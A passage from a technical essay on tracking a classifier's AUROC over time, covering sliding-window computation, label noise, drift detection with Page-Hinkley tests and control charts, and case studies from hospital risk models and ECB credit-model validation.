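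A seventh case arrives, a positive with a score of 0.80. The algorithm drops case 1, adds the new case and goes through the scores again. The negative at 0.60 adds 3 and the negative at 0.20 adds 4, so the total is 7 out of 8 pairs, an AUROC of 0.875.

How the algorithm handles ties matters when a classifier gives many cases the same score. An earlier version, in Brzeziński's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Block-Based and Online Ensembles for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*, sorted tied cases by arrival time. On the first window, that version would give an AUROC of 0.778 because the tied negative arrived before the tied positive. If they had arrived in the opposite order, it would give 0.889.

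With a window of 1,000 cases, scoring a case, training on it and updating AUROC took 7.23 milliseconds, compared with 7.19 when Kappa, a simpler measure, was used instead. Brzezinski and Stefanowski expect this difference to grow only with the logarithm of the window size. The time for the tree updates does grow that slowly, but the pass through the scores visits every case, so its time grows in proportion to the window size.

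Tatti (2019), in *Efficient estimation of AUC in a sliding window*, avoids that computation by grouping neighbouring scores and treating them as ties. In score order, each group may add at most a fraction ε to the positives already counted, so the groups get larger and few are needed. The result is within ε/2 of the exact AUROC, so an ε of 0.02 gives an error of at most 0.01, about half the standard error of the hospital's large window. Tatti's example is a system that looks for abnormal events in corporate computer logs. For 2,000 patients a month, the exact calculation is fast enough. The sorted tree also works for the precision-recall curve, where *Efficient Prequential AUC-PR Computation* reports a speed-up of up to 13 times over full recomputation at a window of 1,000.

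### Why a cumulative AUROC hides a sudden change

Brzezinski and Stefanowski compared four ways of computing AUROC on an artificial stream of 20,000 cases, half of them positive. The classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive. They computed AUROC on a sliding window of 1,000 cases, on consecutive blocks of 1,000, cumulatively on all cases so far, and once on the whole stream.

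When the stream did not change, the cumulative AUROC was lower than the sliding and block AUROCs because it always includes the tree's early mistakes. After a sudden change was introduced at 10,000 cases, the sliding AUROC showed the fall most clearly, the block AUROC showed it late, and the cumulative AUROC hardly showed it.

Suppose AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 at case 10,000. After another 1,000 cases, the sliding window contains only new cases, and its AUROC is about 0.75. The cumulative AUROC covers all 11,000 cases, so about 83% of its pairs consist of two old cases and fewer than 1% of two new ones. If the AUROC for the mixed pairs is halfway between the old and new values, the cumulative AUROC is 0.93, a fall of only 0.02. A hospital that reports "AUROC since go-live" has the same problem, which gets worse with each year of good results before the fall.

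The sliding curve is also much smoother than the block curve, but its estimates are no more precise. Each has the same standard error as an estimate from a block of 1,000 cases. The curve is smooth because neighbouring windows share 999 of their 1,000 cases, so their estimates are nearly equal even when both are far from the true AUROC. Checking after every case also adds false alarms, because the sliding readings include every reading that separate blocks would give and thousands more.

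### What happened when the class ratio changed

The two main test streams each had 100,000 cases. In one, the ratio of positives to negatives went from 1:1 to 1:100, then 1:10, then back to 1:1, changing every 25,000 cases. In the other, it changed gradually from 1:1 to 1:100. The table compares them with two streams with a constant ratio and gives averages for online bagging, an ensemble of ten Hoeffding trees. Recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags. The G-mean is the geometric mean of recall and the share of negatives that the classifier does not flag. Kappa measures how much the predictions agree with the true classes beyond chance. Label noise is the share of cases that the generator is set to mislabel.

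| Ratio of positives to negatives | Label noise | Accuracy | AUROC | Recall | G-mean | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 throughout | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1:99 throughout | 0% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1:1, 1:100, 1:10, 1:1 | 10% | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1:1 sliding to 1:100 | 5% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

In the first two rows, AUROC behaves as the invariance condition predicts. At 1:99 the ensemble labels almost no cases positive, so its accuracy is 0.99 and its recall is zero, yet it still ranks positives above negatives almost perfectly. The G-mean collapses because of the classifier's decisions, not because of the measure itself. Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Classification Measures for Imbalanced and Streaming Data*, enumerated every possible set of right and wrong predictions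 on 160 cases and found that the distribution of G-mean values has the same shape at every class ratio, while the distribution of accuracy values does not.

In another noise-free stream, the class ratio switched abruptly from 1:19 to 19:1, so the rare class became the common one. Accuracy and Kappa changed, recall and the G-mean improved, and AUROC stayed level.

In the last two rows, however, AUROC fell along with the positive rate. The label noise explains this better than Brzezinski and Stefanowski's explanation, that the classifiers could not rank the cases correctly. If 10% of the labels are wrong in a set of 100 real positives and 10,000 real negatives, with the same error rate in each class, 1,090 cases are labeled positive but only 90 of them are real positives. The other 1,000 are ordinary negatives, so no classifier can rank them above the other negatives except by luck.

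If A is the AUROC against the true classes, the AUROC against the recorded ones is

$$0.5 + (a-b)(A-0.5)$$

where a is the share of recorded positives that are really positive and b is the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. The table applies this to a perfect classifier (A = 1) with 10% noise, next to the averages that Brzeziński measured for seven classifiers on streams of a million cases.

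| Ratio | Perfect classifier, 10% noise | Seven classifiers, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| 1:10 | 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| 1:100 | 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.57 |

One ensemble reached 0.57 where the formula gives 0.54, but the match is close enough that little of the result can be attributed to the classifiers. The formula also predicts an average of 0.77 for the stream with three sudden ratio changes, which is what online bagging scored.

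This matters outside artificial streams, because real outcome records contain errors too. Suppose the hospital records 1% of outcomes wrongly, in both directions, and its classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 against the true outcomes. At a 10% positive rate, the AUROC against the records is 0.775. At a 2% rate it is 0.70, because a third of the recorded positives are now errors. The fall would appear even in a very large window, so allowing for sampling noise would not identify it as a false alarm. The hospital would have to check a sample of its recorded positives by hand.

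With more than two classes, whether the class ratio affects AUROC also depends on how the AUROC is averaged. *AUC estimation and concept drift detection for imbalanced data streams* (Wang and Minku, 2020) defines three sliding-window versions. PMAUC averages AUROC over all pairs of classes, regardless of how common each class is. WAUC compares each class with all the others together and weights each comparison by the class's frequency in the window. EWAUC makes the same comparisons but weights them equally.

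Suppose three classes have one-against-the-rest AUROCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. If their frequencies change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 10%, 30% and 60% while the three AUROCs stay the same, WAUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and EWAUC stays at 0.85. EWAUC can still change with the class frequencies, because they alter the make-up of "the rest". But it needs one tree per class instead of one for each ordered pair, and Wang and Minku found it effective and efficient at detecting changes.

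### Windows without positives

A window with no positives has no positive-negative pairs, so its AUROC is undefined. The published pseudocode would divide zero by zero here. Brzezinski and Stefanowski assign such a window an AUROC of 1, a perfect score.

They show the effect with 16 cases and a classifier that ranks all eight negatives above all eight positives, so its AUROC is 0. If all the negatives arrive before the positives, a sliding window of two cases contains only one class in 14 of its 15 positions. Those positions are scored as 1, so the average AUROC across all positions is 0.93. If the classes alternate, every window contains both classes and the average is 0.

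Scoring windows without positives as 1 inflates the average AUROC more as positives become rarer. At a positive rate of 1%, a window of 1,000 cases almost always contains a positive. At 0.1%, 37% of windows contain none, and an unchanged classifier with a true AUROC of 0.80 averages 0.87. If the true AUROC then falls to 0.70, the average is 0.81, which a monitoring team would see as a slight improvement over the original 0.80.

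Brzezinski and Stefanowski also tested how window size affects the sliding AUROC averaged over a whole stream, using a Hoeffding tree on 17 datasets and windows from 100 to 5,000 cases. All but one of the averages were within 3% of the dataset's mean, and they concluded that window size had a negligible effect. The largest deviations were at the smallest windows. On the noise-free 1:99 stream, the average was 0.949 at a window of 100 and between 0.928 and 0.934 at every larger size. The longest gap between two positives in that stream was 700 cases, and about 37% of windows of 100 would contain no positives. If the other windows average 0.92, scoring those without positives as 1 would give the reported average of 0.949.

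The conclusion holds for averages over a long stream, where the errors of thousands of windows cancel out, but a monitoring team has to act on the latest window. On the same 1:99 stream, with a true AUROC of about 0.93, window size hardly changes the average, but the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error for a single window of 0.18 at 100 cases, 0.056 at 1,000 and 0.025 at 5,000.

The advice to keep at least one positive in every window is therefore too weak for monitoring. It prevents an undefined AUROC, but if the true AUROC is 0.80, an estimate from a single positive has a standard error of about 0.27. When a window has fewer than a minimum number of positives, reporting no value is safer than reporting a perfect AUROC.

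Very rare positives also weaken the case for sliding windows over blocks. Brzezinski and Stefanowski went through every possible order of arrival in streams of up to ten cases, and checked how often the averaged AUROC preferred the same one of two classifiers as the whole-stream AUROC. Both methods usually agreed with it 80% to 90% of the time, and the sliding window did better in balanced streams. With one positive among ten cases, though, the blocks agreed more often at every window size except the largest. At a window of five cases, the figures were 94% for blocks and 82% for sliding windows. (These exclude cases in which either method rated the two classifiers equal.)

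### Feeding AUROC to the Page-Hinkley test

A curve still needs a rule for raising alarms. Brzeziński used the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the cumulative sum charts that some hospitals use for imaging models. The test follows a quantity that should stay low, here e = 1 − AUROC, the estimated probability that a random positive ranks below a random negative. After each case it updates the sum

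$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (e_i - \bar{e}_i - \delta)$$

where ē is the average of e so far and δ is the size of change that the team is willing to tolerate. As long as nothing changes, each term is about −δ and the sum drifts down. When AUROC falls by more than δ, the sum starts to climb, and the test raises an alarm once it is more than λ above its lowest point.

Brzeziński set δ to 0.1 and λ to 100. Suppose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and the window holds 1,000 cases. The estimate takes 1,000 cases to reach 0.60. The sum starts to climb after about 330 cases, when the estimate has dropped by 0.1, and the alarm comes after about 1,200 cases.

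With these settings, a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would trigger an alarm only by chance, however long it lasted, because 0.05 is less than δ. To detect it, the hospital would need a δ of perhaps 0.025. But in its small windows, where the standard error is 0.085, the sum would then often climb even when the AUROC had not really fallen.

The table shows results for four artificial streams, each run ten times. The delay is the average number of cases between the change and a correct alarm. The first three streams have a sudden change in what makes a case positive, and in the last only the class ratio changes.

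| Stream | Missed, window 1,000 | False alarms | Delay | Missed, window 5,000 | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change, 1:1 | 2 | 2 | 1,042 | 7 | 0 | 4,640 |
| Sudden change, 1:10 | 0 | 5 | 868 | 1 | 1 | 2,197 |
| Sudden change, 1:100 | 0 | 19 | 1,548 | 2 | 9 | 4,835 |
| Ratio goes from 1:1 to 1:100 | 0 | 0 | 1,339 | 0 | 0 | 4,959 |

False alarms rise steeply as positives become rare. At 1:100 there were 19 in ten runs of 40,000 cases each. The stream has 1% label noise, so a window of 1,000 contains about 20 recorded positives, half of them mislabelled. One badly ranked positive stays in the window for 1,000 cases and enters the sum 1,000 times, as if it were new evidence each time. Longer windows give fewer false alarms but delay the correct ones, and they miss more changes, probably because the classifier relearns before the sum reaches λ. The same test on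 accuracy also gave many false alarms at 1:100 (12 with the short window), so the problem isn't specific to AUROC. Brzeziński suggests that AUROC needs its own settings.

In the last row, AUROC detected all ten ratio changes, and accuracy missed all ten at every window size. Brzeziński counts this in AUROC's favour. But that stream has 10% label noise, and by the formula above, the ratio change then lowers even a perfect classifier's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. With clean labels, a change in the ratio alone would leave a fixed classifier's AUROC unchanged, so an alarm would be false.

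According to Wang and Minku, an earlier comparison of methods for imbalanced streams found that retraining after a Page-Hinkley alarm on prequential AUROC improved classification significantly. Retraining adds little work for a classifier that already learns from a stream, but in a hospital, a committee can spend several weeks investigating a false alarm.

λ has no direct link to a false-alarm rate, so a team has to find it by trial, for instance with the no-change arms of the simulation in the previous section. A more recent detector, in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), avoids this. It watches the uncertainty of the predictions instead of AUROC, splits the recent history into two samples and compares them with a chi-square test, whose significance level sets the tolerance for false alarms.

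### Closing the window after a fixed number of positives

The empty windows and the swings in the estimate both occur because d fixes the number of cases, while the standard error depends on the number of positives. A team can instead close each window once it contains a set number of positives. The table compares the two rules for a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Rule | Positive rate | Cases per window | Positives per window | Standard error |
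|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 cases | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 100 positives | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.027 |
| 100 positives | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.027 |

With 100 positives per window, the same control limit of about 0.755 works at both rates and keeps the false alarm rate at 5% per window. But a window takes longer to fill when positives are rarer, so at a 1% rate the team waits for 10,000 cases instead of 1,000. The hospital would complete a window every two weeks in a month like March, and every ten months at the June rate.

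Waiting for a longer window makes a moderate fall easier to detect. Suppose AUROC has fallen to 0.75 and the positive rate is 1%. Over the next 10,000 cases, a single window with 100 positives has a 57% chance of raising an alarm. Ten windows of 1,000 cases, with a stricter limit that also keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, have a 27% chance of raising at least one. A short window could detect a severe fall sooner, after 1,000 cases.

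To work this way, the sliding algorithm only needs to drop the oldest cases when the window has more than 100 positives, instead of when it has more than d cases. Memory use then depends on the positive rate, since the window holds about 10,000 scores at a 1% rate and 100,000 at 0.1%. A team could save memory by keeping the latest 100 positives and only the latest 1,000 negatives, as AUROC does not need the two classes in their natural proportion. But the positives would then go back much further than the negatives. If all scores had since risen, say because a laboratory recalibrated a test, more of the recent negatives would outrank the old positives, and AUROC would fall even though the classifier still ranks patients from the same period as well as before.

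Very long windows can also average a good period with a bad one, as in the mixed windows of the simulation. Closing each window after 100 positives or three months, whichever comes first, limits this. At the June rate, the hospital would then close its windows with about 30 positives, so it would have to widen the control limit to about 0.72.

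## Hospital risk models tracked by month and by year

Hospital committees meet on fixed dates, so they tend to monitor models by calendar period, regardless of how many positives each period contains. Researchers in Amsterdam charted a model's AUROC month by month and found no drift. A British group fitted lines to 27 months of AUROC values and found a decline in every model. A study of two German hospitals compared whole years and found no change. The reliability of each finding depends largely on the number of positives behind each AUROC estimate.

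### A year of blood cultures in Amsterdam

Emergency doctors order blood cultures to look for bacteria in the bloodstream, and most come back negative. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model that predicts a positive culture from a patient's age, sex, vital signs and routine laboratory results. It ran in the background of the records system at Amsterdam University Medical Centers from October 2021 to September 2022. Doctors did not see its predictions, so the predictions could not influence the outcomes.

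The model scored 3,035 visits, of which 13.4% had a positive culture. Its monthly AUROC averaged 0.78, in line with the 0.75 to 0.81 of earlier validations, but ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. An alert for any month below 0.75 would have gone off at least once. Schinkel's team used control charts, found no month outside the limits, and concluded that the model was stable and needed no recalibration. They also called it robust, because it stayed stable in a year with 328 COVID-19 patients, a group absent from the training data, and a fall in hospital admissions that crossed the control limit for admissions.

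### How the charts set their limits

An individuals chart plots one value per period, here a month's AUROC, around the mean of all the periods. Its control limits usually lie three standard deviations, or three sigma, on either side. The chart estimates sigma from the moving ranges, which are the absolute differences between consecutive months. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the mean moving range is 1.128 sigma, so the limits are

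$$\bar{x} \pm 3\,\frac{\overline{MR}}{1.128} = \bar{x} \pm 2.66\,\overline{MR}$$

For example, monthly AUROCs of 0.80, 0.74, 0.81 and 0.77 have a mean of 0.78 and moving ranges of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.04. The mean moving range is 0.057, so the limits are 0.63 and 0.93. A second chart plots the moving ranges, with an upper limit of 3.27 times their mean, to show sudden jumps.

Moving ranges are a better basis for the limits than the ordinary standard deviation because a lasting change hardly inflates them. If AUROC is exactly 0.80 for six months and 0.70 for the next six, the ordinary standard deviation is 0.052, and limits three standard deviations from the mean would include every month. But only one of the eleven moving ranges is above zero, so the chart's limits are 0.73 and 0.77, and all twelve months lie outside them.

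The charts need no formula for the standard error, since the scatter between months already contains the sampling noise. But this convenience has a price:

- Every month gets the same limits. The monthly positive rate in Amsterdam ranged from 9.2% to 15.6%, which is 23 to 39 positives if visits were spread evenly. The standard error would then range from 0.058 to 0.046.
- Twelve months give only eleven moving ranges, so the estimate of sigma is itself uncertain by about 27%.
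- The limits come from the same months that the chart judges. If AUROC had fallen before October 2021, the centre line would have been lower too, and no month would have looked unusual.

The team can avoid the last problem by setting the limits from an earlier period. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that uses control charts in its monitoring and sets the limits for counts, such as how often staff use an algorithm, from earlier data.

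Schinkel and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.02 for the monthly AUROC, but the lowest and highest of the twelve monthly values are 0.18 apart, so the standard deviation must be at least 0.038. With a sigma of 0.02, the limits would have been 0.72 and 0.84, and both the worst and the best month would have fallen outside them. The standard deviations reported for the area under the precision-recall curve and for the positive rate are also too small for their ranges. Anyone copying the method should therefore recompute sigma from the monthly values.

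### What the Amsterdam chart could have detected

An average month had 253 visits and 34 positives. With a true AUROC of 0.78, the Hanley–McNeil standard error for such a month is 0.049. If the classifier never changed, the gap between the highest and lowest monthly AUROC in a year would average 0.16, and it would be at least the 0.18 seen in Amsterdam in about 27% of years. If the scores follow normal distributions, the standard error is 0.042 and that share is about 10%. Sampling noise can therefore explain the monthly swings, and it was right not to react to the 0.68.

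But a chart this noisy would also look normal after many real falls. With a sigma of 0.049, the three-sigma limits are 0.63 and 0.93. The table shows how often a month's AUROC would be below the lower limit after a real fall from 0.78, with the limits held fixed.

| True AUROC | Chance of a violation in one month | Chance of at least one in twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (no fall) | 0.1% | 2% |
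| 0.73 | 3% | 32% |
| 0.68 | 20% | 93% |
| 0.63 | 53% | over 99% |

If AUROC fell by 0.05, only about one month in thirty would show a violation, and two-thirds of years would have none. The moving-range chart would not help, because with an upper limit of about 0.18 it would allow AUROC to drop from 0.86 to 0.69 between two months without a violation. A single window would need about 290 positives, or eight and a half months of Amsterdam patients, for a three-sigma limit to catch a fall of 0.05 half the time.

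The evidence for robustness is weak for the same reason. The admission rate uses all 253 visits in a month, while the precision of AUROC depends mainly on the 34 positives. A change in the population can therefore cross its control limit long before any effect on AUROC does. The observed AUROC stayed within its limits when the population changed, but it would probably have done so even if the true AUROC had fallen by 0.05.

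They also suggest that the model can handle differences in the positive rate. But within the year, the positive rate varied about as much as chance alone would produce. With 253 visits a month and a constant rate of 13.4%, the monthly rate would have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of twelve monthly rates would typically differ by about 7 points. The observed difference was 6.4 points.

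The yearly average is better evidence of stability than the absence of violations. Averaging twelve months reduces the standard error to 0.014, so the true AUROC over the year was probably between 0.75 and 0.81. This rules out a large fall since validation, but not one of 0.03.

### A line through 27 months of heart surgery

In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, Dong, Sinha and colleagues (2024) used a UK national audit of heart operations on 227,087 adults at 42 hospitals between January 2012 and March 2019. Of these patients, 6,258 (2.76%) died in hospital. They trained five models on the operations up to the end of 2016 and tested them on the remaining 69,891, from the following 27 months. They also tested EuroSCORE II, an established European risk score that uses the same 18 facts about each patient as the five models.

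Monthly death counts are not reported, but an average test month would have about 2,590 operations and, at the overall death rate, about 71 deaths, twice the number of positives in an Amsterdam month.

The study's main measure is a composite of AUROC and four other measures, including the F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall, so it changes with the death rate even if the ranking of patients does not. The composite can therefore fall when AUROC does not. Dong and colleagues also fitted a straight line to AUROC alone for each model, and the table gives each line's intercept and slope. The last two columns show the change that each slope implies over the 26 steps from the first month to the last, and the slope divided by its approximate standard error, which the next part explains.

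| Model | Intercept | Slope per month | Change over 26 months | Slope in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.843 | −0.00068 | −0.018 | 0.9 |
| Random forest | 0.839 | −0.00038 | −0.010 | 0.5 |
| Logistic regression | 0.831 | −0.00093 | −0.024 | 1.2 |
| Support vector machine | 0.831 | −0.00087 | −0.023 | 1.1 |
| Neural network | 0.831 | −0.00140 | −0.036 | 1.8 |
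| EuroSCORE II | 0.766 | −0.00060 | −0.016 | 0.7 |

The published paper gives the slopes without a time unit, but they must be per month. The same group's preprint, *Performance drift is a major barrier* (2023), describes fitting the lines "across year month". The results also require monthly slopes. XGBoost starts 0.004 above the random forest and the lines cross after 13 or 14 steps, so those steps must be months for XGBoost to end below the random forest by March 2019.

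The EuroSCORE II row is doubtful because its line implies an average AUROC of about 0.76, while the same paper gives 0.800 for the whole test period. *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* (Sinha, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.818 for EuroSCORE II on the same test period. For the other five models, the lines agree with the overall AUROCs to within 0.002.

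### Why a line can find what a monthly chart misses

A control chart with only three-sigma limits judges each month alone, so it ignores a run of months that are all slightly low. A fitted line uses every month at once. If T months each have an AUROC with standard error σ, the standard error of the slope is

$$SE_{\text{slope}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{T(T^2-1)}}$$

Doubling the number of months divides the standard error of the slope by about 2.8, because the extra months add data and also spread it over a longer time. For the heart surgery models, σ is about 0.030 and T is 27, so the standard error is about 0.00075 a month. For Amsterdam's twelve months it is about 0.004 a month, or 0.045 over the year, so fitting a line there would not have worked much better than the chart.

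The table compares the two methods for a classifier with 71 deaths a month and a true AUROC that starts at 0.83 and falls steadily. The chart raises an alert when a month's measured AUROC is more than three standard errors below 0.83. The line does so if its slope after 27 months is more than 1.645 standard errors below zero.

| Total fall over 27 months | Chart: at least one alert | Line: alert at the end |
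|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% |
| 0.026 | 19% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 59% | 81% |

The fitted line does better at similar false-alarm rates, but it can't be used until the end of the series, and it suits only slow declines. If AUROC drops by 0.05 all at once, three months before the end, the expected slope is 1.5 standard errors from zero, whereas the expected difference between the average of the last three months and the average of the 24 before them is 2.7 standard errors. A team that suspects a particular event, such as a new laboratory machine, is therefore better off comparing the periods before and after it than fitting a line.

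### How certain the decline is

Dong and colleagues report "strong evidence" of a fall in AUROC for all six models and give a P value below 0.0001 for each. With 71 deaths a month, the sampling error is too large to support this. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, every slope is less than two standard errors from zero. Normal scores give smaller standard errors, but even then only the neural network's slope would be at least two standard errors from zero. The six negative slopes are not independent evidence, because all the models scored the same patients, and a month with unusual deaths would lower every model's AUROC together.

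For the random forest's small slope to reach a P value of 0.0001, the 27 monthly values would have to lie within about 0.003 of the line, but their standard error is ten times larger. The tests probably treated bootstrap results as if they were new patients. The standard deviation of the team's 1,000 bootstrap results for a measure is already the standard error. Dividing it by the square root of 1,000 gives the standard error of the bootstrap average, which approaches zero as the computer draws more samples, even with no new patients.

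The published intervals show this second division. Dong and colleagues report intervals 0.001 wide for the composite measure and list 1,000 as the sample size next to them. Sinha's team reports a test AUROC of 0.834 for XGBoost, with a 95% interval from 0.834 to 0.834. With about 1,900 deaths in the test period, a proper interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.85. Sinha and colleagues warn that in "an over-powered study" readers must interpret statistical significance in its clinical context.

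Juntong Zeng, a peer reviewer, came close to the problem by asking what the paper meant by the "distribution" of a model's metric, since each metric should be one number with an interval around it. Dong (2024), in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews of “Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models”*, reworded the passage to say that the scores came from 1,000 bootstraps, but kept the tests. Zeng also called the declines relatively small and asked whether they mattered in practice. In response, the team extended its fitted lines for net benefit, a measure that weighs correct warnings against false ones, to January 2030. On those lines, the neural network fell from 0.9035 to 0.8808, which the team called clinically significant, and XGBoost fell from 0.9051 to 0.8962, which it did not. Extrapolating almost eleven years from 27 months of data cannot settle whether the declines matter when the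 slopes are this uncertain.

The study's explanation of the decline has a similar weakness. The team matched dips in the composite measure, for example from October to December 2017, to changes in the importance of variables such as age and the urgency of the operation. They estimated importance separately for each month, from roughly 71 deaths each time, so the estimates are noisy. Two noisy series of 27 months will share some dips by chance.

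These results don't show that the models were stable. The neural network's estimated fall of 0.036 is large enough to matter. The difference between two models' slopes is also more certain than either slope, because noise from shared patients partly cancels. The team could test that difference by resampling patients within each month, refitting both lines each time, and measuring the spread of the differences in slope.

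### When the months differ in size

Dong's team does not describe weighting months by size, so a month with few deaths counted as much as one with many. Equal weighting can do a lot of harm in a single hospital, but it probably did little in a national audit. If 71 deaths are expected every month, chance moves the count by about 8, which changes a month's standard error by about 6%.

Suppose the hospital from the first section has eleven large windows, each with an AUROC of exactly 0.80, followed by a small one with 10 positives and an AUROC of 0.68. That reading is only 1.4 standard errors below 0.80. But the first and last months have the most leverage on the slope, so an unweighted line falls by 0.0046 a month, or 0.05 over the year, entirely because of the last month. If each month's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, the small window gets about a twentieth of the weight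 of a large one, and the line falls by less than 0.004 over the year. As with control limits, the hospital should compute the weights from the baseline AUROC, not from each month's own estimate.

If the true AUROC is constant, an unweighted line is not biased, since the small windows are as likely to pull it up as down, but it is noisier than a weighted one. For six large windows followed by six small ones, the standard error of the slope is 0.0052 a month without weights and 0.0036 with them. Doubling the number of patients in every window would reduce the unweighted standard error by about as much.

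The usual P value for the slope can also be wrong because it assumes equal scatter in every month. If the small samples fall in the first three and last three months of the year, the reported standard error is about a quarter too small, and a stable classifier will too often seem to be changing.

### Whole years at two German hospitals

Yearly windows are another way to collect more positives. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained separate models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at a community hospital and at a specialist heart and diabetes centre, then tested them on later years. The table shows the first and last test years at the community hospital. The alert rate is the share of patients whose predicted risk crossed the alert threshold.

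| Condition | Year | Positive rate | AUROC | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 2018 | 14.6% | 0.905 | 22.4% |
| | 2021 | 17.6% | 0.907 | 26.6% |
| Delirium | 2018 | 2.2% | 0.976 | 10.8% |
| | 2021 | 2.6% | 0.962 | 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 2018 | 1.7% | 0.963 | 11.9% |
| | 2021 | 1.7% | 0.956 | 17.2% |

The positive rates changed more in the years between. Delirium's positive rate rose from 1.9% in 2019 to 3.2% in 2020, while its AUROC rose only from 0.969 to 0.972. The team compared every pair of years using Hanley–McNeil standard errors and found no significant difference in AUROC for any condition at either hospital.

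The kidney injury comparison is more informative than the sepsis one. The published test result for kidney injury in 2020 and 2021 implies that the community hospital had about 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,500 to 1,800 had a kidney injury. With that many positives, a comparison of two years has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 in AUROC, so the stable AUROC is good evidence that performance did not change much. If the other years had about as many patients, there were only 130 to 170 sepsis cases a year, and a difference would have to be about 0.04 to be detected with the same probability.

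AUROC for delirium fell by 0.014 between 2018 and 2021, which is about 1.2 standard errors and could well be noise. But AUROC was already close to 1, so the fall is larger than it looks. The share of wrongly ranked pairs rose by about half, from 2.5% to 3.8%.

A changed positive rate can also reflect a change in how doctors record the outcome. At the heart centre, recorded delirium rose while staff were making extensive efforts to recognise it better, and the researchers dropped the years before 2017 because of possible mislabelling. Such a change alters which patients are labelled positive, so a model's AUROC could change even if its scores did not.

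Alert rates at the community hospital rose for all three conditions. The sepsis alert rate rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, a change of about ten times its standard error. The standard error is small because an alert rate is calculated from all patients, not only the positives. The hospital had 7 alerts for each sepsis case in 2018 and 10 in 2021. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues link the increase to patient records containing more observations each year, and also found shifts in calibration for delirium and sepsis. A uniform rise in scores would leave AUROC unchanged, so a committee that tracked only AUROC would have missed the extra alerts.

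## The European Central Bank's yearly test of credit models

The German hospital study compared whole years because a year contains many more positives than a month. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also uses yearly windows, but it prescribes the formula for the test. The classifiers estimate each customer's probability of default over the next year, so a positive is a customer who defaults. Banks use these probabilities to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, so a model that ranks customers badly can leave a bank with too little.

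### What banks send to the ECB

The ECB's *Validation reporting on internal models for credit risk* (2019), a letter to bank boards, launched the yearly reporting in March 2019. The ECB wanted a common set of simple tests to help it choose which models to inspect first and to challenge the banks' own validation reports. *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) contains the formulas. For each default model, the bank reports on the rating process, calibration, the stability of the ratings, and how well the model ranks customers (discriminatory power).

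The sample consists of customers who were not in default at the start of a one-year period. Those who default at least once during the year are the positives. The bank leaves out customers whose rating is more than 12 months old or comes from a guarantor. It keeps customers whose rating an employee changed by hand, so the AUROC measures the bank's whole rating process, not only the model's formula.

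Some portfolios have very few defaults because the customers are large companies or other banks, which rarely fail. A portfolio of 2,000 companies with a yearly default rate of 0.2% has about four defaults a year, while a portfolio of consumer loans may have hundreds. Some banks develop a model together from shared data, but each bank must run the test on its own customers, so sharing a model does not add defaults to the test.

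The 2019 instructions are not legally binding. The obligation to report comes from a decision that the ECB addresses to each bank. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) still require a standardised Excel template for each model. They explain how to file the results but not how to calculate them, so the 2019 document still appears to define the test.

### The statistic S

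The bank compares the AUROC of the latest year with the AUROC from the model's initial validation, using

$$S = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{initial}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{current}}}{s}, \qquad p\text{-value} = 1 - \Phi(S)$$

where s is the estimated standard error of the current AUROC. A large S and a small p-value are evidence of a fall. If the current AUROC is higher than the initial one, S is negative and the p-value is above 0.5.

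The bank calculates s from the ratings themselves with the method of DeLong and colleagues, which Annex 3.1 of the instructions gives as

$$s^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the defaulters' shares}}{\text{number of defaulters}} + \frac{\text{variance of the non-defaulters' shares}}{\text{number of non-defaulters}}$$

A customer's share is the fraction of the other group that the ratings rank correctly against that customer. The table uses Hanley–McNeil standard errors instead, because they need only the AUROC and the number of customers in each group. In every row, AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

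| Current sample | Defaults | s | S | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 500 customers | 10 | 0.092 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Three such years pooled, 1,500 customers | 30 | 0.053 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| One year, 2,000 customers | 200 | 0.021 | 3.8 | 0.00008 |

The ECB asks for S and the p-value but sets no level at which a model fails. At the conventional 5% level, the test is the same as the standard-error limit in the simulation section, except that s comes from the current window instead of the baseline. With 10 defaults, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when the current AUROC drops to about 0.64. A p-value of 0.19 with so few defaults is therefore weak evidence that the model still works.

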